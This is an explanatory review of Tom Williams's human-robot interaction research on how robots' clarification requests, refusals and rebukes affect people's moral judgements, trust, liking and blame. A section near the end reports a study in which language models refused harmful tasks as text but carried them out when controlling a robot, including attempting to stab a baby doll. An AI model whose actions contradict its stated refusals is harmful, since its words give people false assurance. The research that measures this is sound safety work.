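# Tom Williams's research on how robots' norm violations, refusals and rebukes affect trust, liking and blame

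## What do Williams's studies ask, and how do they measure trust, liking and blame?

Tom Williams is a computer scientist who studies human-robot interaction, or how people use, talk to and judge robots. He is an associate professor at the Colorado School of Mines, where he heads the Mines Interactive Robotics Research Lab (MIRRORLab). His faculty page, Colorado School of Mines' *Tom Williams*, lists a joint doctorate in computer science and cognitive science from Tufts University (2017) and funding from the US National Science Foundation, NASA and military research offices. The lab builds robots that understand and produce ordinary speech, and runs experiments on the people who hear them. Some of this work examines what people conclude about a robot, and about right and wrong, when the robot misbehaves or someone asks it to.

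In Mines Newsroom's *Improving the human-robot relationship, one successful conversation at a time*, Williams argues that such judgements matter in practice because people will not use a robot that annoys them or acts inappropriately, whatever its intended benefit. The article mentions a hospital robot that irritated its coworkers until they locked it in a storage closet.

### Robots as perceived moral agents

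The experiments assume that people treat a talking robot as a member of the community that can do right and wrong. Williams and his student Ryan Blake Jackson named this the "Robots As Social and Moral Agents" hypothesis in *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms* (Jackson and Williams, 2019). The argument does not depend on whether the robot really is an agent, so in *On Perceived Social and Moral Agency in Natural Language Capable Robots* they write of "perceived" agency. They add that social and moral agency can occur separately. People expect a driverless car to make moral decisions although it does not interact socially, while Kismet, an expressive robot built at MIT, is sociable but can do almost nothing in the world, good or bad. A robot that both talks and acts can lead people to perceive both kinds of agency.

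People could then blame such a robot for a wrong and withdraw their trust from it. They could also take moral cues from it, since a group's norms (its shared rules about what one may do) shift with what its members do and tolerate. *Voice in the Machine* (Williams et al., 2023) gives the example of a robot that responds weakly to a sexist remark. People nearby may conclude that the remark was not serious, or that the robot approves of it.

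Williams and his colleagues draw on earlier experiments for this premise. In *Do people hold a humanoid robot morally accountable*, Kahn, Kanda and colleagues (2012) had 40 undergraduates each spend 15 minutes with Robovie, a humanoid robot, which then misjudged their performance in a game and denied them a $20 prize. In interviews afterwards, 65 percent held Robovie morally accountable to some degree, though less than they would a human and more than they would a vending machine. Some accused it of lying or cheating, according to the University of Washington's *Robots fighting wars could be blamed for mistakes on the battlefield* (2012). In *How Robots Can Affect Human Behavior*, Briggs and Scheutz (2014) had a humanoid robot refuse a task aloud and show distress, which affected whether people went through with the task and how comfortable they felt ordering it. Malle, Scheutz and colleagues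 (2015) ran two online experiments with 316 people in all for *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* Participants had a stronger expectation that robots should sacrifice one person to save several than that humans should, and they blamed a robot more than a human for failing to do so.

These findings support the premise for many people, but not for everyone. In *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors* (Starr, Malle and Williams, 2021), 38.9 percent of the 370 people who judged a robot rejected the idea that one can meaningfully blame it. The studies also differ on how robots compare with humans. Kahn's students were more lenient with the robot, Malle's participants were harsher on it when it failed to act, and Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, found that breaking a norm raised blame equally for people and machines.

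There was even less evidence on trust. In 2019, Jackson and Williams expected that a robot that seemed immoral would risk losing "trust and esteem", and said they would test this. In *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (2020), they again warned that robots that break norms face social consequences. The examples they could cite from recent research were lower likeability and an impression that the robot was too harsh, neither of which is a measure of trust.

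### Three situations

It helps to separate three cases that the word "violation" tends to run together.

- **The robot breaks a norm.** A household robot overhears a private quarrel and repeats it to a visitor.
- **The robot only seems willing to break one.** Someone tells a robot to "break her phone" while two women are present, and the robot asks which woman's phone to break. This is a clarification request, a question that settles which thing or person a command refers to. The robot's software might never let it break a phone, but the question sounds like consent.
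- **A human breaks a norm and the robot answers.** Williams's own example for Mines Newsroom is a robot that teaches students a game. One student steps out to take a call, and the others ask the robot for a hint, or ask it to go through the absent student's wallet. The robot can refuse, which the researchers call noncompliance, and it can also rebuke the students for asking.

The gossiping robot has done something wrong. The robot that asks about the phones has harmed nobody, so listeners who judge it badly do so because of what they infer. The robot that protects the wallet is in the right but may still offend the people it turns down, and much of the lab's work examines how harshly it should speak.

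### Trust and its parts

Bertram Malle, a psychologist at Brown University, starts from the sentence "I trust you to do something". In his slides *Could Generative Language Models Have Moral Trustworthiness?* he explains that the other party's action promises a benefit but also exposes the truster to a risk. The truster accepts the risk because they expect the other party to have certain attributes. These attributes are of different kinds, so a patient may trust a surgeon's skill but doubt the surgeon's honesty about fees.

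Malle and his colleague Daniel Ullman turned this idea into a questionnaire, the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, or MDMT. Malle and Ullman (2023), in *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)*, describe how they built it. They collected 62 words and phrases such as "skilled" and "honest", and asked people to place each one on a scale between trust in an agent's ability to complete a task and trust that the agent will not put one at risk. They expected two clusters and found four. Ullman and Malle (2019), in *MDMT*, give the resulting 16 items:

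| Part of trust | Subscale | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity trust | Reliable | reliable, predictable, someone you can count on, consistent |
| Capacity trust | Capable | capable, skilled, competent, meticulous |
| Moral trust | Ethical | ethical, respectable, principled, has integrity |
| Moral trust | Sincere | sincere, genuine, candid, authentic |

Participants rate the robot on each item from 0 ("Not at all") to 7 ("Very"), or tick "Does Not Fit", which counts as a missing answer. Researchers average eight of the items to score capacity trust and the other eight to score moral trust. A later version has 20 items and adds a subscale for benevolence.

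People can trust a robot's capacity without trusting its ethics, and vice versa. For example, a robot that selects airport travellers for pat-downs might complete the job ten times out of ten but disregard the airport's procedures when choosing whom to search. A supervisor could have full confidence in its capacity and very little in its ethics. The opposite would be true of a robot that follows every procedure and explains its choices truthfully but finishes only four jobs in ten.

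The details of that example come from *Measuring Gains and Losses in Human-Robot Trust*, in which Ullman and Malle gave 798 people short stories, changing one feature of the robot's behaviour at a time. Ratings of reliability and capability rose and fell together, as did ratings of ethics and sincerity. But information about one quality also moved ratings of the others, and the researchers claimed only partial support for the idea that trust has several parts. Malle and Ullman concede that correlations between the subscales often exceed 0.5. The division into capacity and moral trust is therefore better supported than the division into four subscales.

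Within Williams's own research, a study by Starr and colleagues suggests that the division between moral trust and capacity trust has some use. Participants read about a runaway train in a mine that will kill four miners unless a repairman diverts it onto a side rail, where it will kill one. The repairman asks either a human or a robot assistant for advice. Participants gave the robot clearly less moral trust than the human, 3.7 against 4.5 on a scale from 0 to 7, while capacity trust showed no overall difference. A small laboratory study, *Trust regulation in Social Robotics* (2023), found a similar pattern when a robot violated trust. Among 14 people, moral trust fell sharply, while the drop in performance trust was not statistically significant. With so few people, the study cannot show that performance trust held steady.

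*Towards a Participatory and Social Justice-Oriented Measure of Human-Robot Trust* (2024) argues that the measure may not work reliably when people interact with a real or simulated robot, because its developers validated it on people who read sentences about robots. According to Malle, about 20 percent of people decline to rate robots on moral trustworthiness at all, so an average for moral trust leaves them out.

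### Why liking and blame are different from trust

Likeability is how pleasant and friendly people find a robot. Researchers usually measure it with the Godspeed questionnaire, a standard set of scales in the field. People rate the robot from 1 to 5 on five pairs of opposites, such as "unfriendly" and "friendly", and the likeability score is the average of those ratings.

A robot can be likeable without deserving trust. In Radical AI's interview *Can a Robot Ever be Moral?*, Williams said that people may like a robot that tells them what they want to hear, even if it does its job badly. He also expects people to dislike a robot that refuses their command, even when the command was improper and the refusal is a good reason to rely on the robot's principles.

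Blame is a judgement that an agent is at fault for a wrong. Starr and colleagues measured it with a sliding bar that ran from "No blame at all" (0) to "The most blame possible" (10). Blame concerns a particular past act, whereas trust is an expectation about future acts. The owner of a robot vacuum cleaner with a dying battery may stop trusting it to finish the floor without blaming it. A nurse may blame a robot for a rude remark and still trust it to fetch medicine.

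In the mine experiment, the researchers would have missed an effect on trust if they had measured only blame. People trusted advisers less when they recommended leaving the train on its course than when they recommended diverting it (3.9 versus 4.7), and also liked them less. The data were inconclusive on whether the advice affected blame.

### Face threat

Williams's group compares refusals by their face threat, a concept from the linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson, whose theory of politeness dates from the 1970s and 1980s. They argued that everyone has a positive face, the wish to be approved of, and a negative face, the wish to be left free to act. Face threat is the degree to which an utterance damages either one. A criticism threatens the hearer's positive face, while an order threatens negative face because it presses the hearer to do something.

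Brown and Levinson wrote the seriousness of a face-threatening act as a sum:

W = D + P + R

Here D is the social distance between speaker and hearer, P is the power the hearer has over the speaker, and R is how serious an imposition the culture considers the act. The same refusal weighs more when a junior employee gives it to a director than when one friend gives it to another. Speakers soften heavier acts with apologies, hedges or hints.

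Wording can raise or lower the threat while the robot's decision stays the same. In 2019, Jackson and Williams proposed replies to a command to damage a computer, including a question, "Do you really want me to knock over a computer?", and a rebuke that tells the speaker the request was wrong. The rebuke threatens positive face much more because it openly condemns the speaker, while the question leaves them room to back down. In *Generating Appropriate Responses to Inappropriate Robot Commands*, Jackson treats the choice between such phrasings as a design problem in its own right.

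### How to read a Bayes factor

The group reports most of its results as Bayes factors. A Bayes factor is how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. For example, a Bayes factor of 8 for a difference in likeability between a polite robot and a blunt one means that the observed ratings are eight times more probable if the robots differ in likeability than if they do not.

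That does not make a difference eight times as likely as no difference, unless the reader thought the two equally likely beforehand. The rule is:

odds after the data = Bayes factor × odds before the data

A sceptic who started with odds of one to ten in favour of a difference would end at 0.8 to one, still slightly doubtful. The Bayes factor does not measure the size of the difference, which researchers report separately.

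A Bayes factor below 1 is evidence for no difference. This is an advantage over the p-value, which can only provide evidence against no difference. Starr and colleagues treat anything between one third and 3 as inconclusive, and Jackson and Williams follow a convention that calls values above 100 "decisive". In the mine experiment, the Bayes factor was 6,340 for an effect of the advice on overall trust and 0.51 for an effect on blame, which left the question of blame open. For a difference between human and robot in capacity trust, it was 0.16, or about six to one in favour of no difference.

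### The usual experiment and its limits

Jackson and Williams's 2019 study has a typical design. They recruited 60 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and paid each $1.01. Everyone watched a fifteen-second video of a person chatting with Pepper, a humanoid robot 1.2 metres tall, and then used seven-point scales to answer two questions about what is permissible. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to watch one of two ten-second videos. These had the same structure, but the human's command was harmless in only one of them. Participants then answered the same questions again. Two failed a check on which robot they had seen, which left 58. Other studies replace the videos with written dialogues or, as in the mine experiment, an illustrated story.

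Such an experiment assigns people to groups at random, so it can show that the difference between the two scenes caused a difference in ratings. The harmless version rules out the possibility that any question from a robot, or answering the same survey twice, would have produced the change.

Jackson and Williams acknowledge that they have only survey answers and do not know whether a robot's influence changes what people do, or whether it lasts after they leave the room. Their participants had first read that robots ought to behave ethically, so they were looking for moral problems, which a passer-by might not do. Most had little experience with robots. The early studies of clarification requests did not include a human speaker for comparison, so they cannot show whether a robot sways people more or less than a person would with the same words.

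If trusting means accepting a risk, people who watch a stranger's robot on a screen haven't accepted one. Their trust ratings measure how trustworthy the robot appears, and people with something to lose might act differently. Briggs and Scheutz came closer to measuring behavior when they recorded whether people in the room with a protesting robot went on to finish the task.

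## What does a robot's answer to an immoral command tell people about right and wrong?

Williams and Jackson's work on immoral commands began with a fault in the dialogue software of the late 2010s. When a command could refer to more than one person or object, the robot asked for clarification before any part of the system had checked whether the command was acceptable. In an example Jackson and Williams gave in 2019, someone says "I'd like you to punch Sean," which could refer to either of two people, and the robot replies, "Would you like me to punch Sean McColl or Sean Bailey?"

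### Why the robot asked before it checked

The fault came from the order in which the software did its work. The lab used DIARC (Distributed Integrated Cognition Affect and Reflection), a robot architecture, meaning a set of linked programs that turn speech into action. Jackson and Williams describe its stages:

1. A speech recogniser turns the sound into text.
2. A parser turns the text into a logical formula, roughly "the human wants the robot to punch X".
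3. A third program interprets indirect wording, so that "Can you get the ball?" counts as a request.
4. A fourth looks for the person or object that X stands for.
5. If there is only one candidate, the goal manager checks whether the action is forbidden, and the robot obeys or refuses.

When there were two Seans, the robot asked which one was meant at stage 4 and never reached the moral check at stage 5. Williams, Jackson and Lockshin (2018), in *A Bayesian Analysis of Moral Norm Malleability during Clarification Dialogues*, explain that designers built systems this way for efficiency. The designers had mostly tested them on mugs and boxes, where asking "which one?" does no harm. DIARC was the only architecture Jackson and Williams knew of that could both reason morally and ask for clarification, so other robots that asked for clarification had no moral check.

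They explain why the question sounds like consent using the philosopher Paul Grice's argument that cooperative speakers ask only for relevant information that they need. A robot that would never punch anyone has no need to know which Sean the person means, so a listener who assumes that the robot is cooperative will conclude that it is willing to punch at least one of them. A later refusal does not fully correct this impression, because a robot that declines to punch Sean Bailey has not said whether it would punch Sean McColl.

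### What the experiments found

For the first test, Williams and his colleagues recruited 47 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk. Participants read about a robot with "some rudimentary ethical training" that stood in front of two computers, both important laboratory equipment. They answered three questions on seven-point scales. They then imagined telling the robot to destroy the computer and hearing it ask whether they meant the left or the right one. Afterward, they answered the same questions again.

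| Question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Is it permissible for the robot to destroy a computer? | 2.38 | 3.83 |
| Would the robot think it permissible? | 3.13 | 4.62 |
| Would the robot obey an order to do it? | 4.15 | 5.17 |

The Bayes factor for each increase was above 1,000. Even so, the average for people's own view stayed just below the midpoint of 4, so participants as a group still leaned towards calling the act wrong. Their answers also varied more after the dialogue (the standard deviation rose from 1.85 to 2.38), which suggests that some people changed their minds much more than others. The average for the view they attributed to the robot rose above the midpoint.

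The study had no control group, but Jackson and Williams (2018), in *Robot*, included one in a second text study of 60 people. About half read the "destroy" dialogue, and the rest read one in which the human asked the robot to inspect the computer and the robot asked which computer. Ratings of both the robot's supposed view and the participants' own view rose more in the "destroy" group, with Bayes factors of 9,398 and 107 respectively.

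The 2019 video study repeated this comparison with a real Pepper robot and 58 people. In the opening video, the robot mentions that a colleague's experiment has been running all night on one of the computers, so viewers know the machines matter. The human then asks Pepper either to inspect "the computer" or to knock it over, and Pepper asks which one it should inspect or knock over, the left or the right.

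Ratings again rose more after the harmful dialogue. The groups differed by about one standard deviation on both questions, which is usually considered a large effect. The estimate is rough because there were so few participants, and the plausible range is about 0.5 to 1.5 standard deviations. The Bayes factors were 331 for the view participants attributed to the robot and 310 for their own.

People in the text studies imagined giving the order themselves, while those in the video study watched somebody else give it. Both groups reacted about equally to the harmful dialogue, although the evidence favored "no difference" by only about three to one. Jackson and Williams suggest that a robot may influence bystanders as much as the person it is talking to, but say this needs further testing.

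### Did the question or the command change people's minds?

These results don't yet show that the robot's question caused the ratings to rise, because the two videos differed in the human's command as well as the robot's reply. Viewers of the harmful version heard a person who seemed to work in the laboratory calmly ask the robot to knock over a computer. They may have decided from this alone that there was a good reason to do so, and the ratings might have risen just as much if Pepper had stayed silent.

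Jackson and Williams list this possibility among their caveats. Three years later, Jackson's doctoral thesis, *Agency and Influence* (2022), still listed it as open. He added that the human in the video is otherwise polite and reasonable, so viewers may have trusted that person's intentions. As a remedy, he proposed collecting the first set of ratings after the command but before the robot's question, so that any further rise would have to come from the question.

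The researchers raise two more alternative explanations. People in the harmful condition heard more about knocking over computers, and the repetition may have made the idea seem more normal. Knocking over a computer can also be harmless, for example if it is already broken. The researchers counter that participants thought the act clearly impermissible at the start, with an average rating between 1.8 and 2.6. But participants gave those ratings before they heard the command, so the command may still have changed their idea of the computer.

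A robot's response to an immoral command may change what people believe about the situation without weakening their moral norms. A new employee who hears a colleague answer "smash that computer" with "which one?" may well assume that both machines are scrap, but may still think it wrong to destroy useful equipment. Jackson and Williams acknowledge that their participants might have inferred that damaging equipment is acceptable, that the robot thought these computers unimportant, or that its maker had a good reason to let it knock things over. The participants' ratings don't distinguish between these inferences. The papers often describe a weaker "application" of norms within the current context, and the data support that wording better than the broader claim that robots can weaken moral norms.

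### Checking every reading before replying

Jackson and Williams's repair moves the moral check ahead of the question. When a command is ambiguous, the new module goes through these steps:

1. It lists every plausible reading of the command. For "punch Sean" there are two, one for each Sean.
2. For each reading, it makes a temporary copy of what the robot knows about the world, so that it can try out the action without consequences.
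3. In that copy, it searches for a sequence of actions that would carry out the reading. It checks whether any action or resulting state is on the robot's list of forbidden ones, and whether the conditions for each action hold.
4. It puts each reading on a list of acceptable ones or a list of unacceptable ones, and records the reason for every failure.
5. It chooses a reply according to how many acceptable readings remain.

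The simulation uses only the causes and effects the robot has on record. Jackson explains that it assumes each permitted action will succeed and does not predict whether the robot might fall over on the way. An interpretation of a command can also fail because the robot can't carry it out, so the same procedure stops the robot from offering to do things it can't do.

The researchers illustrate the replies with a simulated robot, two notebooks, a plastic vase and a fragile vase. The robot is not allowed to destroy anything or to pick up the fragile vase.

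| Acceptable readings | Command | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Two or more | "Get the notebook" | Asks whether the person wants the green or the red one |
| One | "Get the vase" | Announces that it assumes the plastic vase and starts to fetch it |
| None | "Destroy the notebook" | Explains why it cannot destroy either one |

Under the new procedure, the robot in the first example would say that it cannot punch Sean McColl or Sean Bailey because punching is forbidden.

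The robot can refuse only actions and states that somebody has listed as forbidden. A vague order such as "Take the thing to the place" may have hundreds of readings, too many to simulate or to mention in a reply. The module also handles only ambiguity about which person or thing a command refers to, so it does not settle whether "Can you punch Shaun?" is a command or a question about the robot's strength.

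To test the repair, Jackson and Williams showed each of 80 people one of two videos. In both, an office worker alone with Pepper decides they deserve a bonus and tells the robot to steal the cash box. With the old software, Pepper asks whether to steal the green box or the red one. With the new software, it says it cannot steal either because "steal" is a forbidden action. People who saw the new version rated the robot as more intelligent (Bayes factor 798) and its reply as more appropriate (7,691). They were also less inclined to think that the robot considered the theft permissible (12,924), or to consider it permissible themselves (18.7).

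This experiment resolves part of the objection to the earlier ones. Everybody heard the same command, and both replies mention stealing more than once, so neither the command nor repetition can explain the difference between the groups. And "steal", unlike "knock over", already implies that the act is wrong. The robot's reply therefore affects what people call permissible.

The old question may have made theft seem more acceptable, the new refusal may have made it seem less acceptable, or both. It is unclear which, because participants gave no ratings before the video and no group saw the robot stay silent. Jackson and Williams therefore conclude that their method reinforced the norm against stealing "or at least avoided weakening" it.

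The very large Bayes factor for the view people attributed to the robot is not very surprising, because one group had just heard the robot call stealing forbidden and had nearly been given the answer. The evidence about people's own moral views is more informative but much weaker.

### Which reason should the robot give?

A robot that refuses a command must also decide how to explain its refusal, and it may have more than one reason. *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully* (Hanson, Briggs and colleagues, 2025), a study from Williams's group and three other institutions, examines commands that a robot should not obey and would struggle to obey anyway. In the paper's example, Alice asks the robot Pepper to bring her Bob's backpack so that she can try to guess his computer password, but Pepper's arms are too weak to carry a backpack.

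If Pepper mentions only its weak arms, it implies that a stronger robot would help with the break-in, which is the same kind of misunderstanding that the question about the two Seans creates. If Pepper mentions only that the act is wrong, Alice may think it can carry backpacks. Giving both reasons avoids these errors but makes the reply longer, and mentioning the weak arms may make the moral objection sound less serious.

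Hanson and colleagues showed 97 people videos in which someone tells Nao, a small humanoid robot, to push a cup onto a sleeping woman, drop it on her or throw it at her. The cup was empty, full of water or full of hot coffee. Changing the contents varied how wrong the command was, and changing the action varied how hard it was to carry out. Each person saw three of the nine combinations and, after each one, picked their favourite of four refusals.

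The videos worked as the researchers intended. On a seven-point scale, average ratings of wrongness went from 4.7 for the empty cup to 6.5 for hot coffee. Ratings of the robot's ability fell from 4.2 for pushing to 2.0 for throwing. The 291 choices came out as follows:

| Reason in the refusal | Choices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Moral reason only | 132 | 45% |
| Moral and capacity reasons | 126 | 43% |
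| Capacity reason only | 13 | 4% |
| No reason | 20 | 7% |

Nearly nine choices in ten included the moral reason. Preferences stayed much the same at every level of wrongness and difficulty, with odds of about 7,000 to one against an effect of either. The researchers had expected that people might want to hear about whichever problem was more severe.

People who wanted only the moral reason often thought it was irrelevant whether the robot could carry out the command. One wrote that the robot's "ability to throw things should not be the decisive factor". Those who wanted both reasons liked the fuller explanation or wanted users to know the robot's limits. Some thought people would stop asking for something once they learned the robot couldn't do it.

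Hanson and colleagues advise designers to include the moral reason in every such refusal and to add the capacity reason selectively. The advice on moral reasons fits the data well, but designers have little guidance on when to add the capacity reason, because neither severity nor difficulty predicted when people wanted to hear it.

The experiment may also have made the capacity reason seem less convincing than it could be. Participants had already read what the robot could and could not do, so the reason told them little that was new. For the easiest task, the robot cited a 10 percent chance of failure, which is a weak reason to refuse anything. The study also measured only which refusal people preferred, not whether the moral reason changes anyone's view of right and wrong.

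### Robots that speak through large language models

The software that Jackson and Williams criticised in 2019 is now outdated. They replaced the reflex question in DIARC themselves, and many newer robots use a large language model to interpret commands and plan actions. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether such a robot's replies change what people consider permissible. Even Hanson's participants watched a robot speak scripted lines. The recent evidence is about what the models do when given a bad command.

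Some robots refuse commands without a dedicated moral module. *HELP* (2025) describes a household robot that was instructed to move an object called a "kitten". Instead of a plan, its language model returned an explanation that it could not manipulate living creatures. The developers warn that they cannot guarantee such refusals.

Other designers put a separate check in front of the model. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) presents a gate that estimates the probability that an instruction is clear, ambiguous, impossible or unsafe. It then makes the robot act, ask or refuse, whichever has the lowest expected penalty. The penalty is 20 points for carrying out an unsafe instruction, 2 for asking about one and zero for refusing it. In tests on written instructions, the gate let through none of the 142 unsafe ones.

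Derner also treats a question about an unsafe command as a mistake, but for a different reason: a person who insists may talk the robot into obeying. Derner's calculation leaves out what the question suggests to bystanders, and the gate can still produce such a question in doubtful cases. Suppose an instruction is either ambiguous or unsafe, and the probability that it is unsafe is p. The penalty is 2 points for asking about an unsafe instruction and 3 points for refusing an ambiguous one, so the expected penalty is 2p for asking and 3(1 − p) for refusing. Asking has the lower expected penalty until p reaches 0.6, so the robot would ask even when the command is slightly more likely to be unsafe than not.

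A more basic problem is that what a model says may not predict what it does. Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026), in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, gave seven leading language models the same five harmful tasks as written requests and as commands to a two-armed robot. The models refused 73 percent of the written requests but only 18 to 25 percent of the commands when they controlled the robot in simulation. When they directed the position of a physical robot's grippers, they refused in 18 percent of 612 trials.

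One task was to stab "the thing that's not the bread", which was a baby doll. In text, GPT-5.6 Sol answered "I will not stab the baby doll". When it controlled the simulated robot, with the same list of objects, it tried to stab the doll in every trial. This is the reverse of the fault from 2019, when a robot that would have refused to punch anyone sounded willing to do it. Jackson and Williams could repair that robot by making its moral check run earlier, because the check worked. In several of these models, the check often fails once they control a robot. Part of the failure is in perception or foresight, since four of the five tasks, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner, look harmless to anyone who overlooks the danger.

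## How harsh should a robot's refusal or rebuke be?

Williams's group started from the principle of proportionality, under which the harshness of a robot's refusal or rebuke should match the severity of the violation. A robot seems rude if it scolds someone over a minor violation, and it may seem to approve of a serious one if it responds mildly.

### A pointed question or a rebuke

In *Tact in Noncompliance* (2019), Jackson, Wen and Williams tested this principle on 58 people recruited through Mechanical Turk. Participants watched videos of Williams's example of a game lesson, in which Pepper teaches Battleship. While one student is out of the room, the other asks for either a hint or a look inside the absent student's wallet.

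Pepper replies with either a pointed question, such as "Are you sure that you should be asking me to look in her wallet?", or a harsher rebuke, such as "You shouldn't ask me to look in her wallet. It's wrong!" Every participant saw all four combinations of request and reply. They rated the severity of the request, whether it was permissible for Pepper to comply, and Pepper's harshness, politeness, directness and likeability. The researchers predicted that a badly judged refusal would reduce teammates' trust in a robot, but they did not measure trust.

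| Request | Reply | Was the harshness right? | Change in likeability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hint | Question | About right (Bayes factor 1.4) | No clear change |
| Hint | Rebuke | Too harsh (about 89,000) | Fell (96) |
| Wallet | Question | Not harsh enough (2.7) | No clear change |
| Wallet | Rebuke | About right (3.0) | No clear change |

The pattern fits proportionality, but the evidence is strong only for the second row. The other Bayes factors for harshness fall in the range that the group usually calls inconclusive. The likeability ratings also don't show that people wanted the robot's harshness to match the request. A model in which the rebuke lowered liking by a similar amount for both requests fitted the data slightly better than one in which its effect depended on the request, so people may simply like a gentler robot more.

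The reply made no difference to whether people thought Pepper could permissibly comply. In the group's studies of clarification requests, by contrast, a robot's question seemed to make a harmful act more acceptable. Jackson and colleagues suggest that the results differ because neither the pointed question nor the rebuke implies that Pepper might obey.

Williams and his colleagues advise designers to err on the side of lower face threat, because the only clear penalty was for excessive harshness. That advice is based on the likeability results. The harshness results gave weak evidence that the gentle reply about the wallet was too soft.

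### What would a robot have to calculate?

Wen and Williams (2022), in *Hidden Complexities in the Computational Modeling of Proportionality*, tried to write the principle as a formula. They give each possible reply a moral value and a social value, and add the two:

moral value = sum over observers of (|Sₐ − Sᵢ| − |Sₐ − S꜀|)

social value = −(sum over observers of Iᵢ × F)

Sₐ is the violation's actual severity, Sᵢ is how severe observer i thinks it is, and S꜀ is how severe the reply makes it sound. A reply therefore gains moral value by moving people's view of the severity closer to the truth. F is how much the reply threatens the violator's face, and Iᵢ is how much the violator cares about looking good to observer i.

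Suppose a remark has a severity of 8 out of 10, but the only onlooker rates it at 3. A firm rebuke conveys a severity of 7 and has a face threat of 3. A mild one conveys 4 and has a face threat of 1. If I, which multiplies the face threat, is 1, the firm rebuke scores (5 − 1) − 3 = 1 and the mild one scores (5 − 4) − 1 = 0, so the robot should be firm. If the onlooker is the violator's boss and I is 2, the scores become −2 and −1, so the robot should be mild.

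Wen and Williams call this model naive and use it mainly to show what it leaves out. Embarrassment grows more slowly as the audience gets larger, so ten extra onlookers matter more when there were two than when there were 102. A victim may not want a robot to speak up for them, because this can make them look unable to defend themselves. The model also treats all face threat as harmful, although some embarrassment may do the violator good. Somebody also has to tell the robot how severe each violation is, even though cultures and individuals disagree about this.

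### Four kinds of politeness

The 2019 study compared only two replies. *What a Thing to Say!* (Mott, Fanganello and Williams, 2024) compared four, one for each strategy that linguists studying face threat have identified.

| Strategy | How it works | The robot's line |
|---|---|---|
| Bald on record (blunt) | States the refusal and the criticism outright | "No, that is absolutely wrong. Your request is unacceptable." |
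| Positive politeness (chummy) | Appeals to friendship and criticises indirectly | Calls the person "friend", then asks, "aren't you trying to get us written up today?" |
| Negative politeness (formal) | Apologises and cites a general rule | Says it is sorry and has a duty to remind the person that "on this team, we don't ask such things" |
| Off record (hinting) | Avoids any open refusal or criticism | "I'm surprised you asked that! What a thing to say." |

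The blunt and formal replies are direct, while the chummy and hinting ones are indirect.

In the laboratory, 31 people from an engineering university played Riley, who is building a circuit with a Furhat (a robot head with an animated face) and a teammate called Sam. While Sam is in the restroom, Riley asks the robot to hand over the code Sam needs to collect payment, to subtract five minutes from their recorded time, to agree that Sam is unqualified, or to play a harmless prank on Sam. Each participant tried all 16 pairings of request and reply.

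In *We Don't Ask Such Things*, Mott, Smith and colleagues repeated the experiment online with 200 people, who each watched four short videos. Participants in both studies used seven-point scales to rate how appropriate each reply was and how likely it was to be effective in dealing with the request.

| Reply | Effectiveness, online | Appropriateness, online | Effectiveness, laboratory | Appropriateness, laboratory |
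|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 5.17 | 5.76 | 5.32 | 5.11 |
| Chummy | 4.63 | 5.24 | 4.12 | 4.62 |
| Formal | 5.13 | 6.14 | 5.00 | 5.85 |
| Hinting | 4.05 | 5.14 | 3.65 | 4.62 |

In the online study, both direct replies did better than both indirect ones on each measure, with a Bayes factor of at least 14 for every comparison. The differences were moderate, and people rated even the hinting reply as fairly appropriate. The researchers had also expected indirect replies to seem less natural, but the online data provided evidence against the type of reply affecting how natural it seemed.

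It is less clear what people liked about the direct replies. Each strategy was tested with only one reply, so its ratings may reflect that particular wording. The direct replies make clear that the request is unacceptable, whereas neither indirect reply contains a refusal. One online participant asked how a teammate was "supposed to know whether that's a yes or no". People may have wanted a clear answer more than formal language.

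### The match that did not appear

Mott and her colleagues had predicted that people would prefer replies whose harshness matched the wrongness of the request. They asked participants to compare the reply's tone with the wrongness of the request, on a scale from 1 (far more polite) through 4 (about the same) to 7 (far more harsh). They then tested whether the effect of the reply depended on the request, which would be an interaction. The evidence was about 22 to one against an interaction online (a Bayes factor of 0.046) and about 10 to one against it in the laboratory (0.097).

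This test may be too strict, because the ideal score is in the middle of the scale. Someone who believes in proportionality will find the same reply softer, relative to the request, when the request is worse, and will find the blunt reply harsher than the formal one whatever the request. These are two separate effects and don't require an interaction. Both were strong. Average scores ranged from 2.83 for the request for Sam's payment code to 3.88 for the prank.

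The ratings of effectiveness and appropriateness are a better test. Higher is always better on those scales, so a benefit from matching should appear as an interaction. It did in the laboratory, with Bayes factors of 13 for effectiveness and 34 for appropriateness. In the larger online study, the Bayes factors were 0.12 for effectiveness, which is evidence against an interaction, and 1.3 for appropriateness, which is inconclusive.

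Mott and colleagues nevertheless recommend what they call bounded proportionality, in which the robot matches its harshness to the severity of the violation but always uses direct wording rather than hints or chummy indirectness. It would respond bluntly to a request that could cause material harm, such as a request to tamper with someone's pay, and formally to one that could hurt someone's feelings.

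The evidence firmly supports direct wording but only weakly supports switching between the two direct replies. Online, people rated the formal reply as effective as the blunt one and somewhat more appropriate, and neither result clearly depended on the request. A robot that always used the formal reply would probably have done about as well as one that switched between the two. The strongest evidence for bluntness comes from the laboratory, where people rated the blunt reply 5.8 for effectiveness against cheating on the time, compared with 5.0 for the formal reply.

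The experiments may also have covered too narrow a range of violations and replies to show the value of matching. All four violations were requests, and Mott and her colleagues point out that sneezing loudly or slapping someone would be more extreme. Online participants rated the blunt reply 3.8 on average, on a scale from 1 (extremely polite) to 7 (extremely harsh), so they never heard a robot be severe.

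### Gentle or direct?

The advice from 2019 seems to conflict with the later results. The gentle reply in *Tact in Noncompliance* was an indirect question, and it did not clearly make Pepper less likeable. Mott's participants preferred direct replies, but they rated effectiveness and appropriateness, not likeability. People could like a robot somewhat less for a reply they still consider right. None of the three experiments measured trust.

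Indirect replies also differ in how clearly they identify the offence. "Are you sure that you should be asking me to look in her wallet?" is more specific than "What a thing to say", which leaves the listener to guess. A direct reply need not be harsh. Online participants rated the formal reply the most polite and most appropriate of the four. A robot that apologises, cites a shared rule and clearly refuses would satisfy both pieces of advice.

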